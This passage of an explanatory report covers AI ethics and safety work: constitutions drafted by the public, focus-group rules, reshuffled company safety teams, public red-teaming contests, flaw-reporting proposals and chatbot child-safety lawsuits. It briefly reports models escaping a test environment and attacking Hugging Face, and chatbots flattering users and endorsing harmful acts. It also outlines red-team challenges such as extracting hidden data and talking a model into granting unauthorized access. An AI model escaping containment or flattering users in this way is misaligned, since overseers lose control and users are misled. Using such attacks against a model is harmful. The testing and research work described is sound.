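The same layers apply to a danger that safety researchers worry about. Testers could check whether a model can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, then whether a beginner gets further with the model than with a search engine, and finally whether companies that sell biological materials would catch an order placed for this purpose.

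Weidinger and colleagues also collected the tests they could find up to October 2023. Most were at the first layer, and 75% covered only text. They found four tests for audio and none for video.

They suggested that their approach could coordinate work between the ethics and safety communities because it covers risks that matter to both. Their list of harms includes stereotypes and the exploitation of data workers as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It covers loss of control over AI in less detail. One category mentions systems that get around human control, but its detailed entries cover problems such as deepfakes, manipulation and overreliance.

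Researchers were still using the three layers two years later, as in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). But the second and third layers are slow and expensive to test. The researchers Bo and colleagues interviewed said they did so few studies of people for the same reasons.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that started as safety research. The company writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle. These choices become training data. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried letting the public write the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), presented at the AI ethics conference FAccT, describes the experiment.

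They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match by race because the survey company didn't track it in a way that allowed this. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without that filter produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements. After voting on 30 statements, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfill, such as having the AI report crimes.

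To choose among these statements, software divided the participants into two groups based on how they had voted, then multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other. A statement needed a score of 0.723 to get in, which kept the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, and got in. If 95% and 60% agreed, it scored 0.57 and failed, even if the first group was twice as large and 83% of all participants had agreed.

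Huang and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.723 only to make a fair comparison with Anthropic's own constitution. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in that constitution. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

About half of the public's ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities, and said more about what a chatbot should do than about what it should avoid.

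Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models were about equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and language, and Anthropic's scored 72.4%. On school mathematics, the scores were 85.6% and 85.2%. But the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The difference was relatively large for disability.

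People who chatted with both models did not rate either one significantly more helpful. The models' ratings for harm differed by 22 points, which was barely significant, but the paper is inconsistent about whether a higher score means more or less harmful.

So a safety method reduced a problem that ethics researchers care about, with no clear loss of ability. It is harder to tell why, because the public's model also more often declined to give political opinions, and a general tendency not to take sides would help on a bias test where the right answer is that there isn't enough information. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) listed this as a question that nobody had yet investigated.

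*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the method promising but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' support protects only people who vote together in large enough numbers to form a group. If wheelchair users made up 2% of each group, a statement that mattered only to them would still fail.

Anthropic did not have to adopt the public's constitution, and it mostly kept its own. But according to the model card for Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, the company added a principle on disability that came from this work.

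### Asking the people most likely to be harmed

Google DeepMind tried a method that gives small groups more say. For *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), the team held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans and paid each participant $150. There were two groups each for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants.

The researchers first asked experts on hate speech what kinds of abuse each community faced. They then used one chatbot to provoke another into producing examples, and picked ones that people might disagree about. In one, a software engineer from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that someone with five years in the industry is no longer underprivileged. A participant worried that this hasty answer could discourage people from applying.

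Two researchers turned comments like this into rules, and outside experts checked whether the rules matched what participants had said. Bergman and colleagues compared the resulting 38 rules with the published rules for Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. Ten of the 38 were about being impartial, while the rules for Claude and Llama 2 included none in that category. Participants also wanted chatbots to cite sources, admit uncertainty and avoid assumptions about the user. The companies' rules focused more on preventing harmful content, which accounted for between 30% and 73% of their rules, compared with 11% of the participants'.

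Claude's rules were the only ones that mentioned existential risk. The participants may still have been concerned about it, but the researchers had chosen examples of offensive or toxic speech for them to discuss, and people shown only such examples are unlikely to bring up dangers like AI-designed pathogens. *CALMA* (2025) similarly notes that STELA draws its rules from examples and themes selected in advance.

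Participants in the focus groups could explain their reasons, which they can't do by voting on Polis, and smaller communities didn't have to win over a majority. But 44 people can't represent four large populations, and Bergman and colleagues didn't claim that they did. They also didn't test whether a model trained on the new rules would harm fewer people. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) cites their method as a precedent for involving communities in tests of health chatbots.

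### What societal-impact teams publish

Some companies also have teams that study how people use their products, which is close to DeepMind's second layer. In 2025, Anthropic's Societal Impacts team published *Values in the Wild*, whose first author, Saffron Huang, had co-led the public constitution project. The researchers used software to look for value judgments in 700,000 anonymized conversations with Claude and identified more than 3,000 values, which the model expressed in different contexts. With this method, a company can compare its model's behavior to the rules the model was supposed to learn, which the earlier experiment didn't allow.

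In the same year, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people on the emotional effects of using ChatGPT. People who used it most each day tended to be lonelier, although that alone doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their loneliness.

Anthropic's team released another study of Claude's users in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A month later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, said its researchers had analyzed types of conversations but had spent less time talking to users about their own experiences. He wanted to do more of this, including research on emotional dependence.

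Only the companies have this much data on real conversations, so outsiders can't do most of these studies without their help. The companies also choose what to publish, so it matters whether the researchers are independent enough to report bad news, and the history of the companies' teams gives some reason to doubt that they are.

### Ethics teams at Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

The best-known dispute began in Google's Ethical AI team, a small research group co-led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said the paper ignored too much relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying at Google, and the company said it had accepted her resignation, though she said it had fired her.

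Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching through old emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. She later joined Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and two other members of the team joined Gebru at DAIR.

Google put its responsible-AI research under Marian Croak, an engineering executive, who said in 2021 that the staff would double to 200. In April 2024 it moved these teams into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building its models. Google had lost the team's leaders and much of its credibility with outside ethics researchers, but it was paying for more research on responsible AI than before.

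In 2021, Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability published findings that the company's photo-cropping tool favored white people over Black people, and that its feed amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in most of the countries the team studied. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the team, also organized a public contest to find bias in the cropping tool.

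Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half its staff a week later, including all but one member of the ethics team. Musk said there was no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Joan Deitchman, a manager on the team, wrote that everyone working on algorithmic transparency and on tools for ethical AI was gone. Twitter didn't say it was moving their work elsewhere.

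Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team was largest in 2020, with about 30 members. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of them to other teams, leaving about seven. It eliminated the rest of the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs, according to the newsletter Platformer.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company policy, and said it was increasing the number of people working on responsible AI there and in product teams. Former members of the team it cut said that the office wrote the rules, while their team had shown designers how to follow them. They also recalled an executive saying that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Before it was cut, the team had warned that an image generator could hurt artists by copying their styles. Former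 members said Microsoft began testing the product publicly without adopting their proposals, but the company said it had made changes in response to their concerns.

In September 2022, Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who had looked for possible harms in new products. A separate Responsible AI team, founded in 2019, worked on problems such as bias in the company's algorithms. Layoffs and a reorganization had already shrunk that team by November 2023, when Meta moved most of the remaining members to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure.

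Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the staff would continue to support work across the company. Business Insider had reported earlier that the responsible AI team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could act. If so, its members may have lost less independence than the headlines suggested when Meta moved them into product teams.

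### OpenAI's safety teams

**Superalignment, 2023–2024.** OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research, and put John Schulman, another founder, in charge of alignment. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. Leike joined Anthropic that month to do similar work, and Schulman followed in August.

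OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Miles Brundage, who led the team, left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's members to other teams. The economists joined the chief economist's group. Brundage wanted to publish more freely and be seen as independent, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. OpenAI said it supported Brundage's decision to leave.

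Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam in charge. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist".

Accounts of what OpenAI's mission alignment team did vary. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted OpenAI's description of work to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* describes a team that explained the company's mission to employees and the public and checked that its operations were consistent with that mission. If the second account is closer, disbanding the team was a smaller loss for technical safety than the breakup of Superalignment.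 According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*, OpenAI called the change a routine reshuffle and said the members would do similar work, but didn't say where.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counted the reorganization as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had made its safety organization report to a head of research.

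The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI shut down its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left that summer, according to *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* in Tom's Guide.

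OpenAI denied disbanding Preparedness, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The company said it still had strong leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that this was largely the arrangement the newspaper had described.

The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether several specialists who report to the same person are still a team. The difference could matter if a danger falls under more than one specialty. For example, if an AI agent broke into other companies' computers to get more processing power for its own training, the cybersecurity lead and the self-improvement lead might each see half of the problem, and Jain would have to notice that the halves were connected.

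### Anthropic's attempt to combine the two

Most of these reorganizations moved one kind of specialist into a product or research group rather than combining ethics and safety work. Google's 2024 move came closer to combining them, because it brought responsible-AI researchers into a lab that also worked on the dangers of advanced AI.

The clearest attempt to combine ethics and safety work is the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic announced in March 2026. It brought together three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, including in cyberattacks; Societal Impacts; and Economic Research, which studies AI's effects on jobs. Clark runs the institute under the new title of head of public benefit. It began with about 30 people, and Clark expected that number to double every year, according to Field in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid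 Pentagon blacklist fight*.

Putting these researchers together could help answer questions that no team could answer alone. For example, the red team might find that a model can do most of a bank's fraud checks, while the economists study who would lose their jobs and the social scientists study which customers the model wrongly flags. Combining the teams also gives them a founder of the company to argue for their budget.

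The institute has no guaranteed share of Anthropic's computing power, however. The company sets some aside for training its biggest models and allocates the rest week by week according to what is most important. Clark didn't anticipate any conflicts over this. When Field asked whether Anthropic was worried about spending more on long-term research while its dispute with the Pentagon threatened its income, Clark had "no concerns". People "tend to buy trust", Clark said, and the company sees its safety research as profitable in the long term. That gives the company a reason to pay for research that reassures customers, but a weaker reason to publish findings that would scare them away. Clark said the founders agreed that disclosure was important, but the institute is too new for anyone to tell how they will act when disclosure becomes expensive.

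### Did merging protect the work?

Companies usually argue that a separate ethics or safety team is easy to ignore. A specialist who sits with the engineers can spot a problem before it is expensive to fix, while a separate team may not see a product until a week before launch. The argument is serious, and Weidinger and colleagues also wanted testing to start when a company first plans a system.

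But they also required that the people responsible for safety tests be separate from the developers, well staffed and able to get their results to decision-makers in time. A developer who knows which test a model must pass can train it to pass that test without making it any safer. A company therefore needs some specialists who help build the product and others who can say it isn't ready. If it moves them all into product work, it may have just as many people working on ethics or safety but nobody whose job is to object.

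Microsoft's case suggests that merging can also make cuts easier. In October 2022, the company could say that most of the team was continuing its work elsewhere. Five months later, only about seven people were left to dismiss, and far fewer colleagues would notice their absence. But keeping a team separate doesn't protect it from an owner who doesn't want it. Twitter dismissed nearly everyone on its team at once, without a merger first.

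At Google, being part of a larger organization may have protected the research itself. DeepMind published its three-layer framework and focus-group study after the Ethical AI dispute, and neither came from an isolated ethics team. But both are about methods, whereas the paper that led to Gebru's departure criticized the kind of product Google was racing to build. Research that helps a company improve its models may be more likely to survive a merger than research that questions whether the company should build them.

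People outside these companies can't settle this question with current evidence. Reporters can learn that a team has closed, and former employees can describe what went wrong. But companies rarely publish how many people work on each problem, how much computing power they get, or how often their objections delay a product. A company that broke up a team of 20 but hired 40 similar specialists elsewhere in the company would get worse headlines than one that kept its team but quietly left it without a budget.

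Departing employees are also an incomplete source. The angriest may be more willing to talk, while some who agree with them may stay silent to keep their jobs. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned if they criticized the company, under the terms of their exit agreements. OpenAI dropped these terms after Vox reported on them, but statements former employees made before then may understate their criticism.

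### Did ethics and safety teams fare differently?

Twitter and Microsoft dismissed ethics staff, while OpenAI mostly moved members of its safety teams to other jobs. This difference could reflect the companies' finances more than their opinion of either field, because Twitter, Microsoft and Meta made their cuts while laying off thousands of people, and OpenAI was growing fast.

The people who left had different options. Gebru started a nonprofit with foundation grants. Leike and Schulman moved to a competing AI company, and Sutskever co-founded another, Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within a few months. Technical safety researchers could move to rivals because companies also need people who can make powerful models follow instructions. A specialist in how face recognition affects Black neighborhoods had fewer such offers, so losing a company job was more likely to mean leaving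 the industry.

The contrast is less clear inside a single company. At OpenAI, the departures of the head of safety systems and the head of ethics became public about a month apart in the summer of 2026.

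## What have public red-teaming events and bias bounties achieved?

When companies test their own products, they choose the testers and decide what the public hears. Public red-teaming invites outsiders to deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, and bias bounties are contests that pay people for finding discriminatory or otherwise harmful behavior. Since 2021, these events have let thousands of people test AI systems and given ethics and safety researchers something practical to work on together. But there are few documented cases of a developer fixing something because of them.

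### How an event works

Organizers first choose which harms participants should look for, such as stereotypes or leaks of private data. They then either admit anyone who turns up or select people who know a particular language or subject. Participants usually use the AI system through a website that records every message, so they can't report only its failures.

Someone who finds a problem submits the conversation and explains what went wrong. Judges decide whether the submission counts and may award points or money. The organizers pass the findings to the developer, who usually doesn't have to act on them.

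Twitter's 2021 contest was the first bias bounty from a major technology company. Rumman Chowdhury led it with Jutta Williams, a product lead on the company's machine-learning ethics team, according to Tech Brew (2021). They gave participants Twitter's photo-cropping code and offered $7,000 in prizes. Entrants found that the software disadvantaged older and disabled people (The Next Web, *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic*, 2021). One entrant won $500 for showing that it favored English text over Arabic.

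The contest did not prompt the repair, however. Users had complained about the tool's racial bias in 2020, and Twitter began changing how it displayed photos in May 2021, two months before the contest, according to Twitter's *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021). Rich Harang, a machine-learning researcher who volunteered for the AI Village, a community of hackers and AI researchers, told The Register (2021) that Twitter now had the usual problem of "how to fix what the participants found". He thought the entrants' methods could also help Twitter look for other biases.

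### Thousands of testers at DEF CON

In August 2023, Chowdhury helped organize a much larger event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. By then Chowdhury led Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI. Its partners were the AI Village and SeedAI, which brought in 220 students from 18 states. The White House supported the event. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. Participants tested eight language models from developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

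The 21 challenges were labeled with principles from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, such as privacy and algorithmic discrimination. Participants tried to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, say that some groups of people were worth less than others, or invent a law. None of the challenges was specifically about weapons or losing control of AI. The closest was probably one in which participants tried to persuade a model playing a system administrator to give them access they shouldn't have.

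Over two and a half days, 2,244 people had 17,469 conversations with the models, according to the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. They submitted 6,384 findings, of which 2,702 (42%) were successful, although the slides give the success rate as 45.39%.

These numbers are a poor measure of which harms are most common, because participants chose what to work on. They held 2,350 conversations for the credit card challenge alone, compared with 1,684 across the three challenges about how models treat demographic groups. Only 414 tested whether a model behaved worse in a language other than English. The top three scorers each won a $4,500 graphics card, which gave people a reason to look for quick points.

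The organizers published a report and a dataset in 2024. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the report's summary, according to which successful attacks often looked like ordinary use. For example, someone who tells a chatbot their opinions may unintentionally push it towards the answer they want to hear. Outsiders could study the conversations, but they couldn't tell which company had the most to fix, because the data didn't identify which company's model had written each answer, and some models had extra safety filters while others had little safety training.

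### From one bad answer to a pattern

At DEF CON in 2024, the AI Village asked for better evidence. Participants, 495 in all, wrote 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024). People from the institute and its safety partner judged whether each flaw was important, supported by the evidence, and contrary to the model's documentation. The organizers had deliberately put exaggerated claims in the documentation so that participants would have plenty to contradict.

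Judges sent most reports back at the first stage, often because they showed one bad answer rather than a systematic flaw. A language model's answers vary, so a single failure could be a fluke. This requirement frustrated some participants, and the judges added $50 awards for interesting single failures alongside $500 awards for patterns. One security engineer who had objected to the rules learned to build stronger cases and won $2,350. The event paid out $7,400 of its $10,000 prize fund.

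A participant with a background in policy research also showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false, and that its documentation seemed to approve of this use. The institute changed the documentation during the event to rule out that use. This should protect a company that reads the documentation before building a product on OLMo, but it would not help someone who asks the model about an eviction, because the model itself hadn't changed.

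While reviewing reports, the team also discovered that they had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they expected. McGregor and colleagues wrote that the next versions of the model and the filter would benefit from the reports. The repair was probably so quick because the developer's staff were in the room, talking to participants and able to edit the document.

### Governments and the UN try it

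In autumn 2024, Humane Intelligence and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an online exercise open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make AI systems give dangerous food advice, plan nonsensical trips or reveal film and television spoilers (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025). The spoilers were a harmless stand-in for information that a system is supposed to withhold.

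The exercise was part of a NIST pilot that also included standard model tests and trials with ordinary users. NIST (2025) concluded that combining the three methods could give a fuller picture of how a system affects people. This approach resembles the company evaluation frameworks that look beyond the model. In September 2026, the agency published a manual on planning such evaluations.

Some of the best performers went on to an in-person exercise at a security conference in October 2024. About 40 researchers there found 139 new ways to bypass AI systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The government never published the results, reportedly for political reasons. A year later, Kennedy and colleagues still described the government partner as "undisclosed".

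Singapore's red-teaming exercise achieved more. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, ran it with Humane Intelligence in late 2024, focusing on cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and more than 300 online participants tested four models. Kennedy and colleagues say the results provided data for new benchmarks that the government was developing.

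In 2026, IMDA's red-teaming moved from bias to applications that leak data, and more than 80 people from 14 countries took part. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, officials said that safeguards that seem strong in English can fail in other languages. These failures matter to both AI ethics and AI safety advocates because they are unfair to people who speak those languages and are a security weakness.

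Smaller groups have started running these tests too. UNESCO (2025) published a playbook with Humane Intelligence that shows teachers, officials and community groups how to test for stereotypes and for AI-assisted abuse of women. In summer 2025, Humane Intelligence and Columbia University had conference participants test one chatbot acting as a therapist and another as a history tutor.

### One form, different needs

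Suppose a bank invites the public to test its new customer-service chatbot. One participant finds that it discourages people with certain surnames from applying for loans. Another gets it to reveal a customer's address, and a third gets it to approve a transfer that should need a human's permission. All three can use the same form to record what system they tested, what happened, which rule it broke and who could get hurt, without having to agree on whether discrimination or loss of control is the greater danger.

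The bank can't judge the three reports the same way, though. One record of the conversation is enough to show that the address leaked. To show discrimination, the first participant needs to send many applications that differ only in surname. If the chatbot discourages 30 of 200 applicants with one set of surnames and 12 of 200 with another, the bank has a pattern to explain. A security engineer can confirm the unauthorized transfer, but someone who knows the communities involved may have to choose which surnames to compare.

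They also need different amounts of secrecy. Loan applicants would benefit from learning immediately about the discrimination, but thieves could use exact instructions for the transfer if the participant published them before the bank fixed the flaw. The conflict between disclosure and secrecy is sharper for tests involving biological weapons, which few members of the public have the expertise to judge.

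Safety-focused contests can therefore look different. In spring 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan ran one on AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to trigger 44 harmful behaviors and succeeded about 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). The prizes came to $171,800, more than 20 times what the 2024 DEF CON event paid. Successes are easier to count when a contest has a fixed list of forbidden actions than when it looks for cultural stereotypes, which people may reasonably disagree about.

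The two kinds of event can still share tools. The same British institute supplied the data format and example code for reports at DEF CON in 2024.

### The call for a safe harbor

People who test AI systems without an invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued, because companies' terms of service often forbid the behavior that testing requires. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies for two protections. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbor would stop companies from suspending those people's accounts, perhaps by letting universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies. Some companies already had access programs for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues worried that these favored people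 who had connections or whose views the company liked.

Signatories of the accompanying open letter included AI auditing researcher Deborah Raji, journalist Julia Angwin and Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang (DailyAI, *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations*, 2024). More than 350 people had signed by June (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, 2024). The request suited both communities because researchers need the same protection to study racial bias as to study whether a model helps people acquire weapons.

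Companies were slower to act. Leading developers promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later Klyman and colleagues judged that few had kept the promise. Some companies paid people who reported security flaws, but none of the seven developers that Longpre and colleagues reviewed offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

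In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, introduced standard terms for protecting AI researchers. CyberScoop reported that companies that adopt them promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, so a researcher still has to check each company's position.

### Where to report a flaw

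Testers who are safe from lawsuits still need somewhere to send what they find. In March 2025, 34 authors proposed a standard report for AI flaws, along with legal protections, bounties and a center that would forward reports to every company affected. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains that a flaw in one company's model often exists in others too. The 34 authors came from 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, Humane Intelligence and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Having employees among the authors didn't commit Google or Microsoft to adopting the plan.

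Several of the same researchers then built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, and released a demonstration in July 2026. In their paper *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Testers wanted short forms, while the people receiving reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem.

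FLARE-AI has six required questions and asks others only when they are relevant. It accepts reports of discrimination, privacy failures and security flaws, but sends anyone reporting child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities, because possessing or forwarding it can be a crime. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly at launch. Users reporting flaws to other organizations had to download their reports and deliver them themselves.

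OpenAI responded with its own program in March 2026, which pays for reports of safety and abuse problems that don't count as security flaws. This is part of what the 2025 paper called for. But the program excludes general violations of content rules unless the tester can show that they lead to harm, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*. Someone who finds that ChatGPT stereotypes a group might have trouble showing that harm. OpenAI handles some biological risks through separate private bounties.

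Seven of the 23 people who wrote the 2024 safe-harbor paper also worked on FLARE-AI. They kept making the same basic demand for more than two years, longer than most signers of open letters do. However, they are mainly researchers rather than campaigning organizations. They have built a shared way to report problems, but they can't make anyone fix them.

### Are these events just publicity?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them much. They examined six exercises, including the 2023 DEF CON event and tests by AI companies. The goals were often vague, and crowds with little time tended to look for failures that were easy to produce. Organizers published specific examples of harmful behavior in only half the cases.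 A company can therefore advertise that thousands of hackers tested its model, yet not disclose what they found or what the company changed as a result.

Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom organized the exercises, agree that red-teaming is no cure-all, but argue that company teams often miss things that matter to users because the teams are too uniform and too attached to the company's own list of harms. Public events bring in people who know how a phrase sounds in their own language or community. They can also help small companies that can't afford a red team. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), from Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, adds that taking part can teach people how AI fails and draw attention to their community's concerns.

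The Singapore exercise gathered knowledge that a company in California would have struggled to find among its own staff. However, the OLMo case is the only one here in which a public event clearly led a developer to make a change, and the change was to a document. Companies may have made other repairs without announcing them. The 2025 proposal would help outsiders find out by tracking whether and how developers address each flaw, but companies can decline to take part unless a law requires audits or repairs.

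## How did child safety and chatbot harms become a shared cause?

Bereaved parents can take a chatbot's developer to court, which gives them leverage that testers who find flaws usually lack. In fall 2024, a nonprofit law group sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and Google on behalf of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide. It was the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company, according to Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety*. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, sued OpenAI. By March 2026, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026).

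These cases drew parents' groups, consumer advocates and privacy lawyers into campaigns for chatbot laws, and AI safety organizations joined them. They won a broad California law in September 2026, after a split over a deal with OpenAI. Two months later, a children's group and a consumer group joined AI safety advocates in asking a court to stop five companies from building more powerful AI.

### Why the issue suits both sides

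People can understand what happened to Adam Raine without a forecast or a statistical test, because the case has an identifiable victim and one company that built the product, sold it and could have changed it.

Lawyers can also use familiar product-liability law, arguing that a company sold something with a dangerous design, such as a car whose fuel tank catches fire in minor collisions. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company wanted to hurt a child. *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* (Mak, 2026) compares this approach with the one that worked against cigarette makers and later inspired lawsuits against social media companies. In a chatbot, the dangerous features might be its humanlike personality and its memory of earlier conversations, both of which can make a lonely teenager more attached to it.

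Safety researchers have their own reason to care about these features. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an official analysis of the California bill, explains that chatbots learn to flatter because developers adjust them using people's feedback, and people tend to like agreeable answers. In a Stanford study that the committee cites, AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did, and users trusted the flattering systems more. Parents worry that such a product might encourage a suicidal child, while safety researchers worry that the model learned something its developers didn't intend and that the company may lose customers by correcting it.

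Both US parties also support action. Florida's Republican attorney general and California's Democratic attorney general have each sued OpenAI, though over different conduct. In addition, 42 state attorneys general signed a letter to AI developers about flattering and delusional answers.

Advocates want laws as well as lawsuits, partly because Character.AI's technology may outlast the company that the families sued. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney opened the bidding for a license to its technology at $20 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

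### California's first bill and the deal with OpenAI

In 2025, Common Sense Media, a group that advises families about media and technology, sponsored California bill AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot, one designed for an ongoing social relationship, if it might foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or have sexual conversations with them. Encode backed the bill alongside pediatricians, parents and Tech Justice Law, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025). Two weeks later, nearly 70 organizations supported the bill, according to the group's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025).

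The state Senate had already narrowed the bill in response to opponents, as the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) records. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies still fought it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, and a milder law, SB 243, passed instead. SB 243 requires companies to have a plan for responding to suicidal users and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

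A week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of the vetoed bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI proposed a rival measure that mostly repeated existing law. Under both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win, CalMatters (2026) reported.

On January 9, 2026, the two former opponents merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would require companies to estimate users' ages, give parents more control, stop advertising aimed at children, and prevent chatbots from fostering emotional dependency in children or simulating romance with them.

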